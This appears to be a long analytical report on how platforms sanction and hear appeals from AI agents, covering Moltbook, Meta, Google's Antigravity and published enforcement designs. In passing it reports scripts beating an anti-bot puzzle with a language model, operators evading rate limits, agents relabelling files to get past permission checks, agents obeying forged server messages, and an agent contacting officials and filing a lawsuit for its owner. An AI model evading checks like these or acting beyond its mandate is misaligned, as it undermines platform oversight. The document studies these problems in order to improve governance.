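MagnaCapax's agent received its suspension notice as an error message when it tried to post. The notice gave the reason, the number of the offence and the length of the suspension, which is more than many people are told. But the script that received it couldn't use this information, so a person had to find the message. The script would fail every puzzle until someone repaired it. Whether such an account commits a second offence depends largely on whether its operator notices and fixes the fault within a day.

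A hold that lasts until the operator responds might suit this kind of fault better than a fixed suspension. Moltbook already uses one for accounts whose owners haven't finished registering. ChatBotKit's *Moltbook Integration and Blocked Account Status* describes an agent that could read the feed but not post or vote until its owner verified an email address and connected an X account. The agent drafted some posts in the meantime.

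The repair that How1337ItIs described also exposes a weakness in the puzzle. Any script can pass it by sending the question to a language model, so passing shows only that the account has access to a model, which need not have written the post or decided to publish it. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that people can pass the check by hand or with a language model and then post automatically through agent accounts. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

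### Who was behind the accounts

Suspending an account is a sensible way to punish an offender who has only one, but the threat of suspension could deter hardly anything on Moltbook, where a new account cost almost nothing. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the security firm Wiz, which found that roughly 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents on the platform, or about 88 each. Wiz also found no real safeguards against one person launching a huge number of agents.

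*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all the comments in the data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person was running all four. Banning the busiest account would have removed about a third of the four accounts' comments and left the operator with the other three accounts.

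Nearly all of these comments appeared on 5 February. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's instruction files had by then set a limit of 100 comments per account per day for almost a week. Under that limit, the four accounts could have posted 400 comments that day, but they posted more than 118,000. Either Moltbook's server did not enforce the limit or the operator found a way round it. An enforced limit would have prevented most of these comments without anyone having to decide whom to punish.

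Li also tried to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An agent on a fixed schedule posts at regular intervals, but human prompting can make them irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each account's posts by their average, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked human-driven and the rest fell in between.

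These shares are rough. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours during the period, so an agent that normally posted every four hours would have had one gap of about 48 hours. If the calculation counts that gap as an interval, combining it with ten four-hour intervals gives a score of about 1.6, well into the human-driven range. But even if the true share of human-driven accounts is much lower, these accounts matter for sanctions, because a person who dictates an agent's posts can remember a penalty and decide whether to risk another, even if the agent has no memory.

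Agents that post on their own still follow their operators' instructions. 10a Labs describes the files in which an operator sets an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If one of those files causes a violation, the cause remains after a suspension unless the operator edits the file.

404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* describes a fault that let outsiders post as any agent on the site during Moltbook's first days. Suspending an account for one of those posts would have punished an operator who had done nothing wrong. Moltbook's later checks still did not show who was posting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which uses data up to 29 March, could not establish whether any given account was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

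### Changing the instructions

Many agents fetch their instructions from Moltbook, so the platform can change what they do without sanctioning any of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues treated six such changes as natural experiments and compared activity before and after each. The table shows four of the changes.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on new accounts (8 February) | Actions per new account on its first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
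| Rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main community (14 February) | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| Same rule | Share of posts there about cryptocurrency | 40.5% | 35.7% |
| Puzzle added to the instructions, and rules on following other agents relaxed (25 February) | Posts flagged as spam | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| Checklist rewritten (about 1 March) | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

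The figures support a weaker claim than Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not, partly because of what else happened that month. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts that only "minted" units of a digital token, 96% of the day's posts, according to Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *MoltNet*.

The limits on new accounts had begun the day before. They allowed a new account 20 comments on its first day, but the average number of actions other than posts fell from about 29 to less than one, far lower than the limits required. New accounts still averaged 3.6 posts, above the supposed maximum of three. A likely explanation is that many of the new accounts existed only to mint tokens and never commented. The same flood occurred in the week before the rule on cryptocurrency, so the drop in cryptocurrency posts may largely reflect the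 end of the flood, and these posts' share of the main community barely changed.

The puzzle's effect is also hard to judge. The share of spam nearly doubled after 25 February, but Moltbook relaxed another rule in the same update. Two thirds of posts were stuck waiting for verification, up from 29%. Since a post isn't public until it passes, readers may have seen less spam even though accounts submitted more. Counting spam among the visible posts would help settle this.

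The March change may be the most useful for designing sanctions. The new checklist included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and the number of posts fell by almost half. The line carried no penalty, but agents went through the checklist every half hour. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, and Moltbook rewrote the rest of the checklist at the same time. Still, the result fits the market experiment, in which sanctions worked on agents that saw their status in every prompt. Adding a correction to an offending agent's checklist might change its behavior more than suspending it for a day. This wouldn't help with custom scripts like MagnaCapax's, which never read the checklist.

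### Agents that complained about spam

Other agents objected to the minting flood. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the minting in communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, and 305 of these were complaints, such as one that called it "mint spam". Complaints came from 21 of the 30 communities that had both received minting posts and discussed them, and from 30 of the 60 that had discussed the minting without receiving any. Feng and colleagues see this as agents enforcing norms, even across community boundaries.

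Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of agents enforcing norms. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. The *MoltNet* data, however, include roughly one complaint for every 2,000 of the close to 600,000 minting posts. The two findings are compatible if agents sometimes object in words but almost never use the tools that would make an offender's content less visible.

Nobody has shown that the complaints changed the spammers' behaviour. A script that posts the same line of code thousands of times is unlikely to read the replies, and its operator may not either. People may also have prompted their agents to write some of the complaints. So a platform has little reason to rely on agents' disapproval as the first step in its sanctions.

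The complaints would have been more useful if they had reached a moderator. In *Spam mitigation*, a request to Moltbook's developers, holstein13 pointed out that users had no tool for reporting bad content. The request listed five accounts, ClawdBotSeventh through ClawdBotEleventh, that were posting identical minting messages. A moderator who received that report could have investigated the accounts together and looked for a common operator.

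### Agents on Facebook and Instagram

Platforms built for people have long treated fast or unfamiliar activity as a sign of spam or a stolen account. An agent working for the account's rightful owner can look like either.

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which was holding protests against President Trump across the United States that day. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a tool based on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bot-like bursts, at about four times the normal rate. About an hour later, an automated review found the suspension was a mistake and restored the account. The coalition said its page was unavailable for about 90 minutes and that organisers remained locked out for longer.

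Meta apologised, but its detector was probably right that software was doing the reading. Meta's mistake was taking down a public page because of it. Slowing the tool to an ordinary reading speed would have contained the activity and still let the coalition speak to its supporters. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting, then corrected this a day later. If the coalition had acted on the first explanation, it might have posted less and left the tool running.

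A few weeks later, Meta disabled the Facebook pages of Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Thomas had given Muse, Meta's own AI agent, access to the pages so that it could post videos. Meta's moderation system flagged the agent as a suspected hacker.

Thomas says he left the whole dispute to the agent. It wrote to journalists, lawyers and his member of Congress, filed complaints with two federal agencies, contacted the FBI and sent a fax to the White House. It also arranged a call with the office of Senator Tim Scott, which listed "Baby Mia" among those to keep informed. After the senator's office stepped in, a Meta employee contacted Thomas, and he soon regained his accounts, which had been down for about a week. He is suing Meta for $75,000 in a lawsuit that he says the agent filed.

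Both accounts were restored, but one belonged to a national protest movement and the other's owner had a senator's help. Thomas's case also suggests what may happen once operators have agents handle their appeals. Contacting a dozen offices took him almost no effort, but each office had to spend time on a dispute that Meta could have settled by asking whether he had authorised the agent. If thousands of operators did the same, the offices that now help people overturn bad decisions would have trouble finding the deserving cases.

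Wikipedia's approach would have prevented this confusion. Bot operators there need approval for a task before they run it, so administrators can compare the bot's behaviour with its approved task. A social network could let account owners register an agent and state what it will do. Its security system could then look for departures from that description instead of from human behaviour.

### Google's Antigravity suspensions

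In the Antigravity cases, Google sanctioned the operators directly. The coding tool's terms forbid using outside software to reach the service, for example by connecting OpenClaw with an Antigravity login. Google may suspend or close the account of anyone who does this. Some developers want to connect outside software so they can use the service they already have with an agent of their choice.

Users who lost access described their cases on Google's developer forum. One post, *Appeal Request*, quotes the notice, which appeared as an error in the coding tool. The notice gave a "violation of Terms of Service" as the reason and invited the user to appeal, but did not identify the violation. The user insisted that they had used only the official, unmodified software.

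Others did not know what they had done and tried to work it out. The user in *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban*, who noticed the suspension on 22 April, found a connection to OpenCode, another coding tool, and removed it. In *Appeal*, a hobbyist guessed that the cause was a script running Google's official tool a few times a day. The hobbyist stopped all scheduled runs on 25 June and promised to use Antigravity only by hand. The user in *Stuck at 403 ToS Violation (Antigravity)* changed several things at once, including network settings and saved logins.

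Some of these changes may have fixed a real violation, but others probably made people give up things they were allowed to do. The hobbyist's case is the clearest example of a vague notice deterring too much, since a penalty for an unnamed offence discourages anything that might resemble one. The operator also learns very little from such a penalty. If the third user regained access and never lost it again, nobody would know which changes had mattered.

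Google's replies varied. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a user asked whether the system had mistaken multitasking for a bot. Someone replying on Google's behalf quoted the rule on outside software, explained that an extension had been contacting the service in the background, and defended the suspension as accurate. The user at least learned what had triggered the detector, though only after posting in public. Someone later asked whether people were still locked out, and one user answered that the problem was solved.

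Replies to the appeal form seem to have been slow. The user who had removed OpenCode expected an answer within 24 to 72 hours and was still locked out after more than 90 hours. The user who had changed several settings had heard nothing after 72 hours.

*Technical Issue*, by sebastian_cuervo, describes an account that Google suspended for six days and then for six more. The user blamed a bug in Antigravity, and the reply cited the rule on outside software. If such software was still connected, the system may have detected it again as soon as the first suspension ended, so what looks like escalation may not be. The user would then have received a second penalty for a violation they didn't know was continuing, much as an unrepaired script on Moltbook would lead to a second offence.

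Another appeal, *Appeal for Account Suspension*, concerns three developers who lost access together while testing Antigravity from one office in Bangalore. Their team blamed a shared internet address and a program that monitored their usage. Suspending all three accounts was a reasonable way to reach the organisation behind them if the program broke the rules. But if the platform linked them to someone else's violation because of the shared address alone, at least some of the suspensions were false positives. Any platform that tries to stop banned operators from returning needs to tell these cases apart, because it will often have to rely on clues such as a shared address.

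Google said in November that it normally gives a warning first. A warning would have suited the user with the forgotten OpenCode connection, who removed the connection after finding it. It would have helped the hobbyist less, unless it also named the conduct Google objected to.

### Why these cases give no recidivism rate

| Case | Sanction | Where the notice appeared | What the operator changed | Response to the appeal |
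|---|---|---|---|---|
| PulsedMedia_Vainamoinen, Moltbook | One day, first offence | Error message to the posting script | Began adding code for the puzzle | None visible by 12 February |
| GanjaMon, Moltbook | Suspension, second offence | Not reported | Rebuilt the agent | None visible by 13 February |
| No Kings, Instagram | Immediate suspension | Not reported | Not reported | Automated review reversed it after about an hour |
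| Joe Thomas, Facebook | Pages disabled for about a week | Not reported | Not reported | Restored after a senator's office stepped in |
| Users of Antigravity | Loss of access, for at least 12 days in one case | Error message in the coding tool | Removed outside tools, stopped scripts or changed settings | Some waited more than 72 hours, and at least one reported a solution |

A handful of reported cases can't show how often AI agents break the rules again after a sanction. These cases are public because an operator complained or a journalist took an interest, so they leave out operators who quietly fixed their agents, abandoned them or opened new accounts. One of the two Moltbook agents had reached its second offence, but that isn't evidence that half of all suspended agents do.

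Most of the reports also end at the appeal or soon after it, so they don't show what happened afterward. GanjaMon's rebuilt version might have passed every later puzzle or failed the next one. The Antigravity users promised to comply, but anyone asking for their access back would promise that, so the promises are weak evidence of what they did later.

Moltbook numbers each account's offences, so it could calculate a recidivism rate if it also counted the accounts that left and linked those run by the same operator. The rate would still need careful interpretation, because a script that nobody has fixed fails again at the first puzzle after its suspension. Moltbook could ask operators whether they had changed anything before their agents resumed posting, and report the two groups separately. If the repaired agents rarely failed again and the others nearly always did, the length of a suspension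 would matter mainly because it gives the operator time to notice the problem.

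## Published designs for sanctioning and hearing AI agents

Researchers designed sanctions and appeals for software agents long before language models could post on a forum. Their designs address some of the problems operators had on Moltbook and Antigravity, such as notices that don't identify the violation, but very few have been tried on real offenders.

### Ostrom's principles as program rules

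*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turns six of Ostrom's eight principles into rules that a program can apply. It states the rules in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true after each event in a sequence. The agents are simple programs that draw on a shared resource, such as the water in a reservoir. One agent, the head, allocates the resource, and another monitors what each member takes.

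When the monitor reports that a member took more than its share, the member's offence count rises by one and the head may impose a sanction at the level matching the new count. In the simulation, a first offence bars the member from requesting resources for 5 rounds, a second for 10 and a third for 15, and a fourth leads to expulsion. A sanctioned member may appeal. A successful appeal ends the sanction and removes the offence from the count, so an overturned sanction doesn't make the next penalty harsher.

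The head both imposes the sanctions and decides the appeals, whereas in Valencia's water court the official in charge of the canal takes no part in the decision. The rules also assume that the monitor never makes a mistake, so the only question on appeal is whether the violation was an accident. The head accepts that it was if nobody has reported the member in the previous 30 rounds. With the monitor checking a tenth of the members each round, a member that takes too much every time has only about a 4% chance of going unreported for 30 rounds, but one that cheats occasionally could easily have a violation accepted as an accident.

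The main test had 100 members, half of them willing to take up to 20% more than their share. Another 5% or so took the wrong amount by accident. The table shows the total amount of the resource the members obtained, minus the amount used for monitoring.

| Rules in force | Resource obtained (thousands of units) |
|---|---|
| No monitoring of members | 765 |
| Monitoring, with expulsion at the first report | 1,000 |
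| Monitoring and graduated sanctions | 1,537 |
| Monitoring, graduated sanctions and appeals | 1,581 |
| Theoretical maximum | 2,002 |

Expulsion at the first report removed well over half of the members, many of them for accidents. Graduated sanctions raised the total by 54%, and appeals added another 3%. Appeals also let off some deliberate offenders, and a few groups with appeals used up their resource early, which no group did under graduated sanctions alone.

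Graduated sanctions produced a large gain partly because Pitt and colleagues built agents that could become more compliant after a suspension, which an agent with a fixed fault can't do. The gain is also measured against immediate expulsion, so a flat five-round suspension might have worked just as well.

The results on monitoring may be more useful to a platform. Checking a tenth of the members used 500 units a round. This more than doubled the total, from 606,000 to 1,306,000 units, when half the members cheated, but cut it from 1,987,000 to 405,000 when every member complied, because the checks used up the resource. A platform with few moderators would likewise do better to watch closely only where it has reason to expect violations.

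Later work divided enforcement into separate jobs. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) summarises a model with five. A detector notices conduct that a rule covers, an evaluator decides whether it broke the rule and how to respond, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether the offender's conduct improves, and a legislator changes rules or sanctions that aren't working. The moderator in Ines's case did the first three jobs. A controller would have noticed that the duplicates rose from forty to sixty after the warning, which suggests that the warning never reached anyone who could act on it.

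Yan and colleagues also built a programming language that lets sanctions depend on circumstances. In their example, an agent that misses a deadline is fined unless it is in an emergency. If the enforcer fails to apply the fine within two seconds, the system removes the enforcer. A forum could write a similar exception for duplicates filed while its search page is broken, but only if someone thought of that case beforehand. One purpose of appeals is to find exceptions that the written rules left out.

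### Johnson's ladder and quarantine

Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases is more specific about AI agents. Its sanctions start with a warning, followed by a limit on how often the agent may act, suspension of privileges such as reviewing, and finally a ban. The protocol treats coordinating with other accounts or abusing the system as much more serious than a bad contribution, so agents still have a reason to choose the lesser offence.

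Ignorance is not a defence under the protocol, because agents and operators can look up the rules and each agent's status. That is reasonable if the published rules are complete, but it would have been unfair to the Moltbook operators whose instructions didn't yet mention the puzzle. An operator whom the platform contacts at the higher steps can pause the agent, fix it and restart it.

The most original part is quarantine for broken agents. The platform gives a quarantined agent's votes less weight and sends its contributions to a low-priority review queue, but doesn't count an offence against it. If nobody repairs the agent within a time limit, it moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions. Operators can also start a quarantine by reporting a fault, which gives them a reason to report faults early.

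The protocol uses the pattern of errors to distinguish malfunction from intent. Badly formatted entries, duplicates and random votes suggest a bug. An agent that keeps approving bad entries and rejecting good ones is probably trying to do harm. This may work for votes, where the platform can compare an agent's choices with the quality of the entries, but many bugs are not random. Ines's agent, for example, made the same mistake every night. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page may also look hostile even though its operator meant no harm. A spammer could add some badly formatted posts to appear to be malfunctioning.

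Quarantine limits the damage from these mistakes. A spammer who gets into quarantine gains little, because reviewers see the posts first and the time limit keeps the spammer from pretending for long. Quarantine makes more work for reviewers, so a platform would need to group similar posts instead of asking someone to read each one.

Other proposals also tie the end of a sanction to a repair. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that every party dealing with an agent restrict it in proportion to a verified breach and restore its standing once it has remedied the breach. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that judgments and sanctions should lead to updates of the AI system, because users need protection from its future actions.

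Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven kinds, including honest, lazy, malicious and broken ones. The simulation ran 30 times at each of two levels of hostility, with 500 rounds per run. No agent ever triggered a sanction, and removing the sanctions ladder changed nothing. Johnson suggests that the protocol may have reduced the influence of bad reviewers before they reached the ladder, or that the thresholds for sanctions were too lenient.

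The paper still reports that 3.3% of honest and broken agents wrongly received a sanction at the second step or above, and 6.8% in the more hostile setting. These figures can't be right if no sanction ever occurred, and the version with no sanctions shows the same 3.3%. The figures therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the ladder rarely punishes the wrong agent.

Johnson also argues that a long window for counting violations, 50 rounds in the simulation, protects agents that make occasional errors. But if the threshold stays fixed, a longer window makes these agents more likely to reach it. An agent that makes one error every 20 rounds averages 0.5 errors in a 10-round window and 2.5 in a 50-round one. A platform that uses a longer window therefore needs a higher threshold to protect such agents.

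### What lasting identity requires

Graduated sanctions work only if the platform can recognise a repeat offender. Agents are easy to copy and often keep no memory, and *AI Identity* (2026) points out that only a link to particular hardware can make one instance unique. Even then, a credential that proves what an agent is doesn't guarantee how it will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

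A good record can add to an agent's temptation to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) considers an agent that others trust with something valuable. If the agent can easily get a new identity, it may gain more by stealing what it was given and starting again than by keeping its reputation.

Nobody has a complete solution. Checks that each account belongs to a different human rely on biometrics or on who knows whom, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that neither method carries over to agents. It suggests model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits as possible substitutes. A model fingerprint seems the least useful for sanctions, because Ines's agent and a stranger's would share the same fingerprint if they ran on the same model.

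Tying accounts to operators is more promising. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a Chinese system that verifies a person's identity once. The person can then link each new agent by registering a cryptographic key for it, and remains anonymous to the platforms where the agent operates. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require registration for agents that take economically significant actions, and to require businesses and platforms to check it. An agent's credential would identify a registered entity, which they call an A-corp, and investigators could trace that entity to the human behind it. They list joint liability as a possible penalty for businesses that don't check.

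For most sanctions, a forum needs to know that two accounts have the same operator, but it doesn't need Ines's name. A code that is the same for all her accounts on that forum but different on every other forum would show this, much like the one-per-person pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick favour. Other forums couldn't use the code to track her.

The privacy objection is still serious. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* notes that small businesses and individuals have good reason to hide their legal identity from every platform their agents visit, since platforms have often exploited such information. Even with anonymous codes, someone must be able to connect the agent to the person, and a government could use that connection against an operator whose agent posted criticism. People whose documents the system doesn't accept also could not run agents at all, however well those agents behaved.

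Deposits avoid some of this because a platform can hold money without knowing whose it is. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes that agents have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. Insurance would be easier on hobbyists because they wouldn't need the full deposit in advance. If 2% of operators lose a $50 deposit each year, an insurer could cover the risk for little more than a dollar per operator. But an insured operator loses less by misbehaving, unless the insurer raises the price after a claim or refuses to pay for deliberate violations.

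*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents put up their reputation as collateral instead of money. This costs a poor operator nothing, but reputation is weak security from anyone who can discard the identity it is attached to. The paper also proposes lasting, cryptographically signed records of misbehaviour that others can check. Such a record could spread one platform's false positive to every other platform, so the platform that issued it would need a way to cancel it everywhere after a successful appeal.

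A platform can limit newcomers without an identity check. In Johnson's protocol, new agents' votes carry the least possible weight, they can't review or dispute entries, and their contributions go into a queue for closer scrutiny. This caps the influence of each account but not of each operator. If a newcomer's vote counted for a twentieth of a trusted member's, an operator with 1,000 new accounts would have as much voting weight as 50 trusted members. Johnson accepts that the limits offer weak protection against someone patient, and recommends adding registration costs for operators and a limit on how fast they can create accounts.

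### Attributing harm among many agents

Knowing who runs each account doesn't establish who caused the harm. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* treats attribution as the main difficulty with sanctions. Investigators can trace a human cartel's decision to a person, but it may be impossible to prove whether agents meant to coordinate or arrived at the same profitable behaviour independently. A sanction could punish an organisation for conduct it never programmed.

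*Operational Agency* (2026) makes a similar point about platforms where agents mostly talk to each other. An agent may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user, and no single person's choices would explain what it did.

Suppose 200 agents on a forum repeat a false warning about some software. The first agent misread an error message, and the others picked up the warning from other agents' posts. Recording an offence against all 200 operators would punish many of them for trusting the forum. Punishing only the first would blame one agent for a small mistake and leave the warning in circulation. The forum could instead hide the warning, slow down replies that repeat it and tell the operators what happened, without recording an offence against any of them.

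If the cause remains unclear, a mild restriction is easier to justify than a ban. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* describes "soft exclusion", in which the agent keeps working but deals with fewer partners, under closer watch or in a separate trial area. The next steps are temporary removal and permanent exclusion. The paper also warns that heavy sanctions on coordination could make agents avoid useful cooperation.

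### Who may appeal, and what the notice should contain

Pitt and colleagues let the sanctioned agent appeal for itself. This has some advantage when the agent is a language model, because it can attach its log within seconds. But a stateless agent may have no information about the incident beyond the notice, and it can write a persuasive defence of almost anything. The operator knows the instructions, can repair the fault and bears the loss. A sensible arrangement would let the agent prepare an appeal but require the operator to confirm it, which would also stop an abandoned agent from appealing forever.

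Someone whose work an agent damaged may think the platform was too lenient, and users who relied on a banned agent may want it back. Johnson's protocol lets any agent, even a newcomer, make an urgent report about content that is clearly illegal or causes immediate harm. If the report seems credible on a first check, the platform hides the content and then reviews it fully. A similar right to request a review would suit people an agent has harmed. Users who only want a banned agent back could give evidence in its operator's appeal.

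Only trusted agents may file an ordinary dispute in Johnson's protocol. That makes sense for disputes over what an entry should contain. But if a platform applied the same rule to sanctions, new agents could not contest them, even though the platform has the least information about new agents and may misjudge them most often.

An appeal can succeed only if someone knows what to contest. None of these designs lists everything a notice should contain, but the failures on Moltbook and Antigravity suggest most of it. The table shows the information a program-readable notice could have given Ines about the one-day suspension.

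| Item | Entry for Ines's agent |
|---|---|
| The rule, in the version that applied that night | Search for existing reports before filing |
| Every post that counted as a violation | Sixty report numbers, each with the earlier report it repeats |
| The step on the ladder and when it ends | Second step, 24 hours |
| What the agent may still do | Search and read, but not post |
| What has to change | Confirm that the search works before filing |
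| How to appeal, by what date, and who decides | A form, 30 days, and a moderator who did not impose the suspension |
| A digital signature | Proof that the notice came from the forum |

The second item would probably have exposed the mistake about the nineteen distinct reports, because Ines or the moderator could have compared each one with its supposed duplicate. The signature matters because a forged suspension notice could be an easy way to shut down a competitor's agent. Several models in Munirathinam's trials abandoned their task when they received a server message instructing them to leave.

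### Keeping automated appeals manageable

Johnson's protocol has three defences against excessive disputes. It limits how many disputes an agent can file in a given period. It deducts reputation for frivolous disputes and rewards successful ones. After a set number of disputes over one entry, it freezes the entry and passes it to a human administrator.

Limits on appeals against sanctions should apply per operator rather than per account. If an operator with 50 suspended accounts can file three appeals for each, reviewers could get 150 appeals, which is 25 hours of work at ten minutes each. A limit of three appeals per operator cuts that to half an hour, provided that one appeal can cover many accounts with the same problem.

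A charge for losing is riskier. Suppose an appeal requires a deposit of 10 dollars, which the operator gets back only by winning. If q is the chance of winning and V is the value of the account, appealing is worthwhile when

qV > (1 − q) × 10.

An operator whose account is worth 100 dollars would appeal if the chance of winning were above 9%. A hobbyist whose account is worth 5 dollars would need a chance above 67%, so many people with good cases would give up. A platform could avoid this by making the first appeal free and charging only operators who have recently lost several appeals.

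Reviewers also need some independence. Johnson sends disputes to a new panel that excludes the original reviewers. That panel should also run on a mix of models so that it doesn't share the original reviewers' errors.

In Johnson's design, people become involved only at the last stage, when someone contests an arbitrator's decision or the disputes reach their limit. That may be too late for serious sanctions. Software can settle appeals that depend on a checkable fact, but a person should decide before the platform permanently bars an operator, keeps a deposit or treats several accounts as belonging to one person, because these decisions can do lasting harm and often require judging intent.

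### Checking actions in advance

Some researchers would rather make violations impossible than punish them. Yan and colleagues call this "regimented" enforcement, as opposed to "regulated" enforcement, in which an agent can break a rule but faces consequences. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*. He argues that society doesn't monitor how doctors think, but requires evidence from independent sources before a pharmacist hands out a controlled drug. Platforms could likewise require independent evidence before an agent takes a risky action.

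Under his model, an agent that wants to release new software first declares this to a central hub. The hub gives it an identifier for that one action and a list of required proofs. The agent then collects signed statements from separate services, for example that the tests passed, that two people approved the code and that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each statement carries the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another action. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule, refusing the request if anything is missing.

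This doesn't depend on the agent's memory, fears or identity, so it would work equally well on a stateless agent and on one that had just opened its tenth account. Graduated sanctions apply only after at least one violation, which is hard to accept if that violation deletes a company's database.

The best experimental support comes from Abdullah X's file experiment. The software that checked original permissions let no improper transfer through, and agents using it finished 95.6% of tasks lawfully, compared with 86.5% when there was no rule. Agents got round the weaker software by relabelling files, which shows that an advance check is only as reliable as the record it consults. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts this limit, since his hub can confirm that a service signed a statement but not that the statement is true.

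Suppose the forum had required proof from its own search service that no earlier report existed. On the night the search page broke, Ines's agent could not have obtained that proof, so the forum would have blocked all the duplicates and nobody would have received a wrongful ban. But the forum would also have blocked the nineteen reports of a different fault, along with every other agent's reports until someone fixed the page.

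Overhead also limits Salfeld-Nebgen's model. He accepts that it may be too high for routine, high-volume actions, and most of what agents do on a forum is routine. If each report required three signed statements, an agent that files 9,600 reports in a night would need 28,800 statements.

The main objection is that many harms appear only in a pattern. One report, vote or friendly comment breaks no rule, but ten thousand from the same operator might. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that his model doesn't stop an agent from dividing a harmful plan into legitimate steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues add in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, because they can reinforce one another's errors. Their analysis covers agents controlled by a single organisation. The problem is likely to be worse on an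 open platform, where nobody controls all the agents.

Advance checks and sanctions suit different conduct. A code repository could require proof before an agent merges code or deletes a project, and apply graduated sanctions for excessive comments. A platform can also base a check on recent history, such as by refusing an account's hundredth report in an hour, but it then needs to know which accounts have the same operator.

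### One ladder, three offenders

Suppose a forum combines several of these ideas. Operators verify their identity once, and all their accounts carry the same code. Each account needs a refundable deposit of 5 dollars and can post five times a day in its first month. The ladder has four steps:

1. A warning to the agent and its operator.
2. A limit of five posts a day.
3. A suspension of the agent until the operator explains what has changed.
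4. A ban on the operator and all of the operator's accounts, with loss of the deposits, once a moderator has confirmed it.

Using several accounts to get round a limit leads directly to the fourth step. The forum can also quarantine an agent that seems broken, holding its posts for review for up to 14 days without counting an offence.

Ines's agent has an old account, so the limits on newcomers don't affect it. It files forty duplicates on the first night and gets a warning that she doesn't read. After sixty more reports the next night, a moderator sees the same error in all of them and quarantines the agent, which keeps any more duplicates from reaching the forum. Ines reads the notice a week later, sends her log and repairs the search check, which prevents another flood. The moderator then releases the reports that were distinct. If she had never replied, the agent would have moved to the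 ladder after 14 days.

Tomas runs one agent that answers his customers' questions and another that replies to every new thread with an advertisement for his business. He reads the warning and ignores it. Quarantine doesn't apply, because the second agent is following his instructions. The limit of five posts a day reduces the nuisance, but he doesn't think changing the instructions is worth an hour of his time. The suspension stops the advertisements. He could get the agent back by falsely claiming to have changed it, but another violation would get both agents banned. That gives him a reason to make the change, though a careless operator with nothing else on the forum might abandon the agent instead.

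The third offender opens 50 accounts to post links to a fraudulent shop. Because the accounts share an operator code, the forum can see that one person is using them together to get round the posting limit, and a moderator can ban them all on the first day rather than give each a first warning. The spammer has posted at most 250 links and loses 250 dollars in deposits.

| Measure | Ines's faulty agent | Tomas's careless operation | Spammer with 50 accounts |
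|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on new accounts | No effect | No effect | At most 250 posts a day |
| Warning | Unread | Ignored | Skipped |
| Quarantine | Stops the duplicates | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Five posts a day | Not needed | Fewer advertisements | Skipped |
| Suspension until repair | Only if she never replies | Stops the advertisements | Skipped |
| Ban on the operator | Not needed | Discourages a false promise | Stops the spam |

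The spammer might instead buy 50 other people's verified identities. Each account would then have a different code, so the forum would have to recognise the accounts by their behaviour. If that takes ten days, each account will have posted 50 links. At 2 cents a link, an account earns 1 dollar and loses its 5-dollar deposit, so the spammer is 200 dollars worse off even before paying for the identities. At 20 cents a link, each account earns 10 dollars, so the forum has to catch it within five days or ask for a deposit of more than 10 dollars.

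Similar behaviour is also weaker evidence than a shared code, because fifty accounts that post alike may belong to fifty honest people who installed the same popular agent. The moderator could hold their posts and ask each operator for an explanation before confirming a ban. Genuine operators can show when and why they set up their agents, while the spammer would have to invent fifty believable histories.
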